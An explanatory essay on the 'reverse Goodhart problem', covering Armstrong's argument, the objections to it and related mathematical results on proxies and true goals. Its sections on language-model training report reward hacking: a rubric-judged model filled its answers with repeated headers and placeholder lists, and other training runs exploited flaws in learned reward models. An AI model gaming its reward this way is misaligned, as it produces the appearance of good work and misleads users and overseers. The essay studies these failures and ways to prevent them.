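# The reverse Goodhart problem: when optimizing a proxy helps the true goal

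## Goodhart's law as two separate claims

People who want to improve something they cannot measure directly often measure something else that usually goes along with it, and then try to raise that measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that the measure then stops being a good guide. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He was describing a relationship breaking down, and did not specify in which direction the two quantities would diverge or predict that the thing people care about would get worse.

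Many later readers, including AI safety researchers, have drawn the stronger conclusion that optimizing a proxy hard enough damages the true goal. In 2021 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this does not follow merely from using a proxy. For some pairs of proxy and goal, optimizing the proxy raises the goal faster than it raises the proxy itself. He called this the reverse Goodhart problem.

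*Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, retells a Soviet story about a factory that planners graded on the number of shoes it produced, and that soon made large numbers of tiny ones. The number of pairs is the *proxy*, written U, the measurable stand-in that the factory tries to raise. The *true goal*, V, is what the planners wanted, say the number of people who get a pair they can wear. *Optimization* is the search for ways to raise U, whether by a factory manager or a training algorithm. The difference between goal and proxy, W = V − U, is the *error term*.

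Suppose the factory has leather for 1,000 adult pairs, and someone wears every pair. Up to that point, each extra pair adds one to both U and V. To get beyond 1,000, the manager cuts up 200 adult pairs and makes 400 children's pairs from the leather, 300 of which go to children they fit. U, the number of pairs, is now 1,200, and V, the number of people with usable shoes, is 1,100. Then he cuts up another 100 adult pairs and makes 300 pairs too small for anyone, which raises U to 1,400 and lowers V to 1,000. The *slope*, the change in V for each unit gained on U, starts at 1, falls to one half, and ends at minus one half.

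AI training still produces curves of this shape. Developers now often train language models on open-ended tasks by having a second model, the judge, check each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. Training pushes the first model toward answers that score well. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B in this way on medical questions. Every 20 steps, two judges graded its answers to 1,000 questions from a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard. One judge supplied the training reward, and the other, a stronger model from another company, was not used in training. Both scores rose at first. The independent judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On a science task the fall was much steeper,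 from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which meet criteria about structure but add little content.

The stronger judge is only an estimate of quality. A constant bias would only shift its curve up or down, but a bias that changes with the model's style could bend the curve downward while the other curve rises. Yang and colleagues concede that the divergence alone cannot rule this out. They also ran almost every configuration only once. Still, the same pattern appeared on both tasks and at three model sizes, and almost all of the training judge's mistakes were giving credit that the stronger judge did not give.

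### Armstrong's two claims

Armstrong (2021), in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a short post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, starts from a proxy that roughly equals the goal in the circumstances people are used to. That rough equality is what makes it a good proxy in the first place. He then separates two things that people mean when they say such a proxy has a Goodhart problem:

1. Maximizing U does not increase V as much as maximizing V would.
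2. When someone strongly maximizes U, V starts to increase more slowly, and ultimately starts to decrease.

He calls the first a tautology, since the best way to maximize V is to maximize V. The second is a claim about a particular U and V, and it can be false.

The simplest mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant catalog shows how the first claim can hold without the second. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus random noise, as when an employer ranks applicants by a test that measures ability imperfectly. An applicant with a very high score probably has high ability and probably also had some luck. If ability and luck both follow a normal distribution around zero with the same spread, an applicant's expected ability is exactly half the score. Picking the top scorer therefore gets the employer less ability, on average, than picking the ablest applicant would, which is the first claim. But expected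 ability rises by half a point with each extra point of score, so the second claim fails because selecting harder on the test never lowers expected ability.

A reader of Armstrong's post objected that the ordinary notion of Goodhart's law already covers this, because it concerns deviation from the objective in any direction. The reply in the thread was that people who invoke the law usually mean that the true goal eventually falls, and that an upward deviation would be much less of a problem, a "suboptimal improvement" rather than an "inevitable disaster". The reply seems right about usage. A warning that success on the proxy will wreck the goal is a reason to stop, whereas a warning that one could have done better is only a reason to look for a better proxy when time allows.

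In the reverse case the second claim turns upside down. When someone strongly maximizes U, V starts to increase at a faster rate, and ultimately grows more than twice as fast as U. The figure of two comes from the way Armstrong builds his first examples, by taking 2U − V as a new goal, so that a slope of 0 turns into a slope of 2. All the cases fit on one scale:

| Slope of V against U | What one more unit of the proxy brings | Where it belongs |
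|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | More than two units of the goal | Reverse Goodhart problem, final stage |
| Between 1 and 2 | More than one unit of the goal | Reverse Goodhart problem, early stage |
| About 1 | About one unit of the goal | Familiar circumstances |
| Between 0 and 1 | Less than one unit of the goal | Ordinary Goodhart problem, early stage |
| Below 0 | A loss | Ordinary Goodhart problem, final stage |

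These numbers are meaningful only if U and V share a scale, because doubling every proxy score would halve every slope. Armstrong's condition that U roughly equals V in familiar circumstances provides that scale by fixing the slope there at about 1. Measurements from real training are rarely calibrated this way. In the rubric experiment, the two judges' scores differed throughout, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points, so only the sign of the slope is reliable. It was positive at first and negative after step 240.

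The first claim still holds in the reverse case, because someone who optimizes U and gets more V than expected could have gotten even more by optimizing V directly. But this claim alone is no reason to expect damage. That takes a further premise, which Armstrong looks for in the particular character of human values.

### A limit to the first claim

To prove the first claim, let a be the available option that scores highest on V and b the one that scores highest on U. Then V(a) is at least as large as V(b), by the definition of a. They are equal if a and b are the same option, and otherwise V(a) is larger.

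This assumes an optimizer that finds the top option. A learner that improves by small steps may get stuck before reaching it, and then the quantity that guides it best may not be the one its designers care about. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes work from 2010 by Sorg and colleagues on what they called the optimal reward problem. In this problem, a learner with limited reasoning can do better at a task by pursuing a different reward chosen by its designers than by pursuing the reward it observes.

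Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a result of this kind for policy gradient, the main family of methods for training language models by reinforcement. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training strengthens answers that score above the model's current average and weakens those that score below it. In the simplest version of their setting, the strength of the push is

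rate of change of an answer's logit = (its probability) × (its reward − the current average reward),

where the logit is the number from which the model computes the answer's probability. The first factor causes the trouble. An answer that the model rarely gives gets only a weak push, however good it is.

In the worked example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and three bad answers have −1 each. At the starting point where the best answer is rarest, the model gives it with probability 0.05, the mediocre one with probability 0.5, and each bad one with probability 0.15. The average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0. Training on the true reward raises the best answer's logit at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre answer's at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the best answer becomes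 less likely even though its logit rises.

Then learning stalls. As the model comes to give the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the mediocre answer barely earns more than average. The best answer still earns about 0.2 more than average, but it has become so rare that this has little effect on learning. If its probability has fallen to 0.001, its logit rises at about 0.0002, some 250 times slower than at the start. The model will eventually stop favoring the mediocre answer, but only after a very long time.

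If the designers instead score the mediocre answer at −1, the same as the bad ones, they make a gross error by the true standard. The average reward at the start becomes −0.9. The best answer is 1.9 above that average and every other answer is 0.1 below it, so probability moves directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues simulated both versions and saw this difference. Under the true reward, the delay was longer when the best answer was rarer at the start.

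By their theorem, for any length of time T, if the initial probability p of the best answer is small enough, training on the true reward takes at least T longer to come near the maximum true reward than training on the false one. Training on the false reward takes time of order at most 1/p, while escaping the mediocre answer under the true reward takes time of order at least (1/p)^(14/13). As p shrinks, the gap in time grows without limit, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly because the exponents are close. Ignoring constants, it reaches 10 only when p is about one in ten trillion. The real ratio may be larger, since the second figure is a lower bound. The theorem also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and answers that share no features, so that strengthening one does not directly strengthen another. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, the mediocre one may not delay training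 at all. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay grows, and training may never reach the best answer.

The researchers tested whether the trap occurs in a real language model by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that each carried two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 for an answer that obeyed both instructions and 0 otherwise. The faulty proxy gave 0.5 for each instruction obeyed. When the model already obeyed one instruction much more often than the other, training on the proxy could teach it only the easier one, while training on the true reward could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work.

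This experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test the more surprising half of the theorem, because here the true reward did better than the proxy. The proxy gave mediocre answers too much credit, whereas in the theorem a proxy helps by giving them too little. The result is also fragile, since in the setting where the all-or-nothing reward came out ahead, it succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither instruction. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of instructions and reported those they judged representative, including some where the model learned both instructions with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

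Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a proxy with more errors can give better training results. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models (networks that predict which answers people prefer) and used a further reward model to define the true reward. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model that ranked answers least accurately, at 77.8%, produced the second-largest gain in true reward, 0.329. The most accurate one, at 86.4%, produced a gain of 0.278. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the most accurate one produced the larger gain of the two. No run trained directly on the true reward, so the experiment only compares faulty proxies with each other. The case that a false reward can beat the true one rests on the theorem and the simulations.

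That case concerns the speed of learning, while Armstrong's reverse case concerns which outcomes the proxy favors. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the false and true rewards rank the same answer highest, so a perfect maximizer would choose it under either. For that optimizer, the first claim still holds, as a tie, and the false reward loses its advantage. A reverse Goodhart problem would persist with a better optimizer. It requires that strong optimization of U lead to outcomes that gain even more on V than on U, which depends on the two quantities and the available options, not on the speed of learning.

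## The mirrored goal: flipping the sign of the proxy's error

Armstrong gets his first reverse cases from ordinary ones by changing a single sign. The true goal is the proxy plus the error term, V = U + W. Subtracting the error instead of adding it gives another goal, the *mirrored goal*:

V′ = U − W = U − (V − U) = 2U − V.

In familiar circumstances W is close to zero, so V and V′ both roughly equal U, and experience there does little to show which of the two U is a proxy for. Elsewhere V and V′ differ from U by equal amounts in opposite directions. If V rises by s for each unit increase in U, then V′ rises by 2 − s. If V has a slope of 1/2, V′ has a slope of 3/2, and if V has a negative slope, V′ has a slope above 2. Every ordinary Goodhart problem therefore has a corresponding reverse problem with the same proxy.

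Armstrong had already used the construction in a 2019 post, *All I know is Goodhart*, which imagines a nail factory. V is the number of true nails the factory makes, and U is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximizes U gains control over more and more of the world's metal and turns it into straight pieces, while the output of nails collapses. The figures in this table are invented:

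| Straight pieces (U) | True nails (V) | Mirrored goal (V′ = 2U − V) | Slope of V since the last row | Slope of V′ since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 20 | 18 | 22 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 12 | 68 | −0.8 | 2.8 |

V′ gains more than twice as fast as U in the last row, which is the only one where V falls.

Armstrong calls V′, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, an odd thing to want. A buyer who wants plain rods but will take nails at half price would have this goal. If every nail is also a straight piece, V counts a nail as 1 and any other piece as 0, U counts both as 1, and V′ counts a nail as 1 and any other piece as 2. The last row has 12 nails and 28 other pieces, so V′ is 12 + 56 = 68. The agent serves this buyer well but not perfectly, since 40 plain rods would have been worth 80.

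Flipping the sign of the error changes the slope of the true goal only where the error varies. If the error is constant, like the judge's bias in the previous section, V and V′ both have a slope of exactly 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies this to language models that produce many answers and keep the one with the best proxy score. A constant error doesn't change how the answers rank, so choosing from more of them cannot steadily lower the true reward. The paper also summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that besides the familiar rise and then fall, the true reward can, under certain conditions, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

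### Objections to the construction

Readers of *The reverse Goodhart problem* raised several objections to the mirrored goal. One called it cheating because V′ is defined using U, which makes the measurement part of the goal. Armstrong replied that V and V′ are symmetric, since anyone who starts from V′ can define V as 2U − V′, and then V is the one with the proxy built in. He is right that the formula doesn't show V′ is cheating, because whether U appears in it depends on how one writes it. For example, "nails count once and rods twice" describes V′ without mentioning U, the total number of pieces.

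Another reader thought that Armstrong was begging the question by assuming a convenient function without giving real examples. That complaint would be fair if he had claimed that reverse cases are common, but one constructed pair is enough to show that they exist.

The next dispute was about whether V′ is more complicated than V. Let U be gross domestic product (GDP) and V human flourishing. Then V′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which looks more complicated than flourishing alone. Armstrong answered that the two are almost equally hard to define. GDP is, by assumption, easy to define, so nearly all the difficulty lies in defining flourishing, which is part of both goals.

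This settles how hard V′ is to write down, but not how likely it is to be anyone's goal. A common rule halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to state it. If GDP takes 50 bits to define, twice GDP minus flourishing could be about a quadrillion times less likely to be the goal than flourishing, even though 50 bits is very little compared with a full definition of human flourishing. So the reader had a point. But this argument relies on knowing that V is the simpler goal, which is a special fact about V, and Armstrong concluded that expecting damage requires some such fact. The gap in complexity also varies, and it is tiny in the nail factory, where the two goals differ only in whether a rod counts as 0 or 2.

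One reader raised a more searching objection, that Goodhart's law is about all the proxies one might have picked. If one is drawn at random from all the measures that have correlated with V so far, the reader argued, then with probability 1 it will not correlate with V outside the observed range. The reader said the same of measures that have correlated with V′. U is one of these and does keep correlating with V′ outside that range, but the chance of drawing it was zero. Armstrong had U only because he chose it first and constructed V′ from it.

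Armstrong said he knew Goodhart's law as an observation about human society and asked for a reference to the mathematical version. The reader had none and described the claim as an intuition. Armstrong also offered a counterexample, a goal equal to the largest of several variables. In practice, optimizing most simple proxies made from those variables also increases this goal. Suppose V is the height of the tallest of three towers and U is the height of the first. An optimizer may take bricks from the other two towers to build up the first, which may lower V for a while. But once the first tower is the tallest, every foot added to it raises both U and V by a foot.

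A probability of 1 assumes some way of drawing proxies at random, which nobody in the discussion specified, and the towers show that the answer depends on the goal. The later paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the intuition more firmly, with a theorem about the number of bits of information that a proxy reward carries about the true one. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe, and would do better with a policy that ignored the proxy. Under a companion result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, some proxy improves on present performance however few bits are available, provided that the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

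These results describe what to expect from a proxy that carries limited information, so a single favorable pair does not contradict them. They do suggest that the selection objection is sound as practical advice. The mirrored pair is safe because of the order in which Armstrong picked the goal and the proxy. Someone who wanted 2U − V and had to find a proxy for it from past experience would not have that protection.

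Another commenter made a similar point with a rifle. The bull's-eye is at 0 on a line, and V = −|x| is minus a shot's distance from it in inches. The shooter's aim is slightly off, so better ammunition brings the shots closer to 1. The matching proxy is U = 1 − |x − 1|, which equals V for every shot left of the bull's-eye. As shots move from 0 to 1, U rises from 0 to 1 and V falls from 0 to −1. V′ rises from 0 to 3 and peaks at 1, where the rifle was pointing. Adopting V′ as the goal amounts to painting the target around the bullet hole. Someone who had aimed for V′ from the start would almost certainly have missed it too, in some other way. The commenter concluded that Goodhart's law comes from the difficulty of aiming accurately, not from anything peculiar about human values.

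Armstrong did not answer this comment in the thread, and it is hard to fault as a remark about practice, because people do not get to choose their goals to suit their proxies. But a miss need not produce a decline. Suppose the first shots land ten inches to the left and the rifle points at −1 instead of 1. Every improvement then brings the shots closer to the bull's-eye, and V rises until they settle an inch short of it. V falls only if the proxy's best point lies beyond the goal's best point on the path that optimization takes. Even when the rifle points at 1, the shooter ends up one inch out instead of ten and loses only the last inch of the gain. The commenter explained disasters separately, as cases where someone forgets a whole dimension. For example, a shooter who controls a bullet's direction but not its range may send it far past the target.

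### A repaired version of the law

One participant in the discussion tried to restate Goodhart's law so that it would survive Armstrong's examples. The repaired law starts from the idea that two quantities should be presumed unrelated unless there is a good reason to think otherwise, and then proceeds in three steps:

1. A powerful optimizer that maximizes U will by default go far outside the circumstances in which people saw U and V rise together.
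2. The fact that they rose together in those circumstances is not in itself a good reason to expect the same far outside them.
3. By default, then, the connection breaks, and V regresses to its mean.

GDP and human flourishing fit the defaults. The main reason to connect them is that they have been correlated so far, and maximizing GDP with great power would create conditions very different from any seen before. GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing" do not fit the defaults, because the second quantity includes GDP, which is a good reason to expect the two to be connected under all conditions. The reason is even stronger for GDP and its logarithm, since they always rise together.

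Another kind of exception to Goodhart's law is the relationship between an object's mass and the number of protons and neutrons in it. This relationship comes from basic physics and holds over a vast range of conditions, so even a strong optimizer of mass would stay within that range. An extreme optimizer could gather enough matter to form a black hole, and then Goodhart's law would apply. The equality of inertial mass (resistance to being pushed) and gravitational mass (the pull of gravity on an object) would hold even there.

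Armstrong welcomed these distinctions. They answer the cheating objection better than his appeal to symmetry did, because they explain the difference between V and V′ by the reasons for expecting a connection to last. They also show that the third step, in which V falls as it regresses to its mean, assumes that V started above that mean. This is plausible for human flourishing, since people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, but it doesn't follow from how proxies work. If V started below its mean, the same step would raise it. Once V settles at its mean, it stops changing, so the slope of V is 0 and the slope of V′ is 2. The slopes below 0 and above 2 occur only while V is falling.

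### The slope when goal and error are normally distributed

Probability theory makes it possible to calculate which errors lead to an ordinary case and which to a reverse one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat optimization as selection. Out of a large population of options, keep those with a proxy score above a threshold m, and then raise m. Their error, ξ, is the proxy minus the goal, so U = V + ξ, and ξ is the error term W with its sign reversed. (An early passage of the paper has the sign the other way round, but the lemma used here and its proof have it this way.)

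Suppose that V and ξ together follow a normal distribution around zero. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive if the proxy tends to overrate good options and negative if it tends to underrate them. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, as m grows, the average goal among the selected options approaches

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

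The fraction is the slope because, for normal variables, the expected value of V at a given U is U times the covariance of V and U, divided by the variance of U. Since U = V + ξ, the covariance is a + c and the variance is a + b + 2c.

The slope is greater than 1 when a + c is greater than a + b + 2c. Subtracting a + c from both sides leaves 0 > b + c, or

c < −b.

So the proxy has to underrate good options by enough to outweigh the error's variance. A covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size, so this is possible only if the error varies less than the goal does.

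Suppose that a = 4 and b = 1. If the error is independent of the goal, c = 0 and the slope is 4/5 = 0.8, which is the early stage of an ordinary Goodhart problem. The mirrored goal then has a slope of 1.2. If instead c = −1.5, the slope of V itself is 2.5/2 = 1.25, without mirroring. The error then tends to fall by 0.375 for each unit that the goal rises, so a high proxy score is a sign of an even higher goal, because the proxy tends to underrate options that do well on the goal.

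With independent noise in the proxy, the slope is a/(a + b), which is always below 1. The employer's test in the previous section, which illustrated the simplest mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's catalog, is the case a = b, with a slope of one half. Suppose instead that the noise is in the goal. A charity counts the meals it serves, and its guests' welfare equals the meals plus other influences unrelated to the number of meals. The error is then independent of the proxy rather than the goal, so c = −b and the slope is exactly 1. Selecting on the meal count brings no disappointment on average, even though the count leaves out as much as a noisy test might.

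The formula also makes precise the objection that the goal was chosen after the fact. Since V′ = 2U − V and U = V + ξ, the mirrored goal is V + 2ξ. For the employer, that is ability plus twice the applicant's luck on the day of the test, and no employer wants to hire for luck. So when a proxy is a noisy measure of something people already care about, the mirrored goal is unrealistic. A proxy that consistently underrates success is much easier to imagine, and it can satisfy c < −b without any mirroring.

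### Benign Goodhart and heavy tails

Majka and El-Mhamdi call their normal case *benign*, which is easy to confuse with the reverse case. They mean that the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected options goes to zero, while the average goal keeps rising toward its maximum. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, their formula gives a correlation of about 4.5/m for a large threshold m. At a threshold of 20, the correlation is about 0.22 and the average goal is about 16. At 100, the correlation is below 0.05 and the average goal is about 80. Nearly all the options that clear a very high threshold lie just above it, so their proxy scores hardly differ, and which of them is best depends mostly on the errors. But they are all far better than the options below the threshold. The slope remains 0.8, so this is an ordinary Goodhart problem that never gets past its early stage. *Take Goodhart Seriously*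 (2025) uses "benign" more loosely, for settings in which optimization stays useful because extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error.

The fading is also slow. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model with independent errors. By its rough rule for normal distributions, a proxy whose error has a tenth of the goal's spread stays informative until selection is stricter than about one option in 5 × 10²¹.

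El-Mhamdi and Hoang get a very different result when extreme errors are less rare. Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only like a power of 1/x, far more slowly than under a normal distribution. They let the goal vary evenly between 0 and 1 and gave the proxy an independent power-law error. As the threshold rises, the average goal first climbs, then drops sharply, and finally returns to 0.5, its value with no selection. At that point a high score shows only that the error was huge, so selecting by it wastes effort but does no worse than picking at random. This is the repaired law's regression to the mean, derived from an explicit model, and the final slope is again 0 for the goal and 2 for its mirror image.

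The average goal can fall below that level only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so it looks harmless by the usual measures. But extreme errors are more common for worse options. As the threshold rises, more of the options above it are very bad ones, and the average goal falls without limit.

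## Proxies more cautious than the goal

The mirrored goal is an odd thing to want, so Armstrong also gives two more natural reverse cases in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. In one, the proxy is a concave function of the true goal V that always rises with V but by less and less, such as log V or −e^(−V). In the other, someone who cares about total or average welfare tries to do the best for whoever is worst off. Both are *cautious proxies*, which undervalue large gains in the true goal.

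A footnote to the post adds that the proxy must be scaled to roughly equal the goal over the usual range, so that its caution shows only outside that range. Armstrong gives no numbers. As an illustration, suppose V is usually around 100, and stretch and shift the logarithm to match it there:

U = 100 + 100 × ln(V/100).

One more unit of V then adds 100/V to U, so one more unit of U brings V/100 units of V.

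| True goal (V) | Proxy (U) | Slope of V against U |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 110 | 109.5 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 169 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 10 |

Between 90 and 110, the proxy and the goal are almost the same. Above 200, the goal grows more than twice as fast as the proxy. This is the final stage of a reverse Goodhart problem, and it occurs here without any mirroring.

The other function, scaled in the same way, is U = 200 − 100 × e^(1 − V/100). It gives 109.5 at V = 110 and 163 at V = 200, but it never reaches 200. Once V passes 800, U can rise by less than a tenth of a point, so a measurement with an error of that size couldn't tell a goal of 800 from one of 8,000. A goal that rises very steeply relative to the proxy is therefore of little use to anyone who has to rely on the proxy.

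### The scaling objection

One reader of the post found the scaling "a bit fishy" and wanted to judge a proxy by the actions it guides. The reader pointed out that people who maximize V, log V or e^V will all do the same thing, "barring uncertain outcomes". The three functions rank sure outcomes in the same order. The commenter with the rifle also called the absolute scale fairly meaningless, since the result is the same.

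The objection is correct for sure outcomes, even when the slope is below 1. If the proxy is e^V, scaled to match at 100, the slope at V = 200 is only 0.37. The optimizer still picks the best option, although a slope that low looks like the early stage of an ordinary Goodhart problem. Only the sign of the slope matters here, and it is always positive when the proxy is an increasing function of the goal. So log V is a counterexample to the claim that strong optimization of a proxy must eventually lower the goal, but not a very interesting one, because it ranks sure outcomes exactly as the goal does.

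The scale matters once someone weighs the proxy against something else. Suppose each unit of V takes half a unit of effort. Someone maximizing V minus effort never has a reason to stop, but someone maximizing the cautious logarithmic proxy minus effort stops too early, at V = 200, where another unit of V adds only half a point to U.

Uncertainty about outcomes makes a larger difference. In another invented example, the choice is between an even chance of V = 1,000 or V = 50 and a sure V of 300. The gamble has an expected goal of 525. On the logarithmic proxy, its two outcomes score 330 and 31, an average of about 180, while the sure 300 scores 210. Moving from the gamble to the sure 300 raises the expected proxy by about 29 and lowers the expected goal by 225. This is an ordinary Goodhart loss, with a slope of nearly −8, even though the proxy ranks every sure outcome correctly.

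Whether this is a real loss depends on what the person wants. Someone who doesn't think 1,000 is worth twice as much as 500 may be right to take the sure 300, but then expected V was not their true goal. *CurveRL* (2026), a paper on training language models, similarly says that no such function is preferable in itself as a training objective, and that the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk.

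### Cautious proxies in training

Averaging over many questions has the same effect as averaging over chances. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that several popular algorithms for training language models on answers marked right or wrong in effect maximize an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. For rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, the function is close to the logarithm. Maximizing any such function is equivalent to maximizing the probability itself when there is only one question, but Davis and Recht say the practical effects of the choice of function are hard to guess when there are many.

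For example, suppose a model answers one question correctly 10% of the time and another 80% of the time, and a change in training moves these rates to 20% and 60%. The average rate falls from 45% to 40%, but the average logarithm of the rates rises, because doubling the low rate outweighs losing a quarter of the high one. Training to maximize the average logarithm would therefore favor this change.

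This loss may be temporary. Davis and Recht note that all these functions have the same best solution if the model is flexible enough to get every question right. The logarithm may even help the model reach that solution faster, because it weights each question by one divided by its success rate. A question the model gets right 1% of the time therefore counts 50 times as much as one it gets right half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on an approximation to the logarithm outperformed the standard methods on every model and task tested. Changing the objective can help a learner that improves by small steps, as with the deliberately false reward of Shang and colleagues.

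Developers also use cautious functions to limit the reward for improving answers that are already good. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaced each score from a reward model with the logarithm of the predicted probability that people would prefer the answer to a reasonably good reference answer. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With the raw scores, and a weight of 1 on the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about ten. With the transformed scores, the factor is 1.01.

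In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed reward gave better results at every strength of that penalty. With the raw reward, quality declined when the model moved far from its starting point. But the reward they flattened was learned, which made it a faulty proxy, and the benefit came partly from ignoring very high scores, where the reward model was unreliable. If the reward had been the true goal, there would have been no such errors to guard against. The technique has since spread. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a bounded, S-shaped function of the score, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists diminishing returns at high scores among the remedies for models that exploit flaws in their reward.

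### Doing the best for the worst off

Armstrong's two examples are related, because the worst-off proxy takes the logarithm's caution to its extreme. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) describes a family of objectives that researchers use to study how to divide resources, with an adjustable number α. At α = 0 the objective is total welfare, at α = 1 it is the sum of the logarithms of each person's welfare, and as α grows without limit only the worst-off person counts.

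One commenter imagined an agent that gives 90% of its weight to the worst off and 10% to attainable utility preservation, a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve other goals. The commenter expected average welfare to fall if the agent dropped the penalty and cared only about the worst off.

For example, suppose three people have welfare of 10, 50 and 90, and an optimizer wastefully levels them to 30 each. The minimum rises by 20 and the average falls by 20, from 50 to 30, so the slope is −1.

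The loss can occur without waste if some people are harder to help than others. Suppose two people have welfare of 90 and 45, and raising the second person's welfare by one unit lowers the first person's by two. Equalizing them leaves both at 60, which raises the minimum by 15 but lowers the average from 67.5 to 60.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) calculates the largest share of the highest possible total welfare that a fair division can lose, assuming that any mixture of two possible divisions is also possible. When everyone has the same maximum possible welfare, maximizing the minimum among n people loses at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² of that total. For two people this limit is one ninth, or 11%, and the example with 90 and 45 reaches it if each person's maximum is 90. For nine people it is 64%. Maximizing the sum of logarithms loses less, at most 6.7% for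 two people and 44% for nine. The loss can be larger when people's maximum welfare differs greatly.

These percentages measure how far total welfare falls short of what optimizing it directly could have achieved. They represent an actual decline only for a society that starts near the best possible total. They are also worst cases, and the loss may be small when people's needs and preferences are similar.

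Another commenter noted that the damage is limited because an average can never be lower than the smallest number in it. If the welfare of the worst-off person grows without limit, average welfare must too. In the example with three people, the average must exceed its original 50 once the minimum passes 50. Whether the minimum can rise that far depends on the resources available. If nobody's welfare can exceed 30 after the levelling, the society remains worse off permanently. Raising the minimum protects total welfare less if the population can change. For example, replacing ten people at 10 with one person at 50 raises the minimum fivefold but halves the total.

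### Proxies that are lower bounds on the goal

The commenter's observation holds for any proxy that is a lower bound on the goal, meaning that V is at least as large as U in every outcome the optimizer can reach. The goal then ends up no lower than the final value of the proxy, which is the proxy's starting value plus its gain. The goal's own starting value was the proxy's starting value plus the error term W. Subtracting one from the other gives

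fall in V ≤ (W at the start) − (gain in U).

For the three people, W starts at 50 − 10 = 40 and the minimum rises by 20, so the average can fall by at most 20. It falls by exactly 20, because levelling makes the average equal to the minimum.

If the proxy also matches the goal in familiar circumstances, W starts near zero, and optimizing the proxy from there cannot lower the goal much. The scaled logarithm has both properties, since ln(V/100) is never greater than V/100 − 1. Even with gambles, someone who starts with a sure 100 and accepts only changes that raise the expected proxy will never bring the expected goal below 100. The loss from 525 to 300 was possible because the gamble's expected goal was far above its expected proxy.

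The worst-off proxy has both properties only if people start out about equally well off. In the example, the minimum was 10 and the average was 50. Adding 40 to the minimum would make the proxy equal the average at the start, but it would no longer be a lower bound. After the levelling, the proxy would be 70 and the average would be 30.

The familiar Goodhart failures involve proxies that overstate the goal rather than understate it. A shoe factory makes at least as many pairs of shoes as the number of people who get a wearable pair from it, and a nail factory makes at least as many straight pieces of metal as nails. A high value of such a proxy doesn't guarantee any minimum level of the goal.

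Guaranteeing a lower bound in unfamiliar circumstances is hard, since that is where nobody has compared the two quantities. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive one from an assumption about familiar circumstances. They take a reference policy, meaning an existing way of behaving, and assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r under it. They then train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Let g be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let D be its chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far its behavior departs from the reference. Their theorem states that

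gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

At the reference policy both sides are zero, so the bound equals the true gain there. Suppose r = 0.8 and g = 2. If D = 5, the guaranteed gain is 1.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the agent gets the same proxy reward by moving much further from the reference policy, with D = 20, the bound becomes 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8, so the true reward may have fallen.

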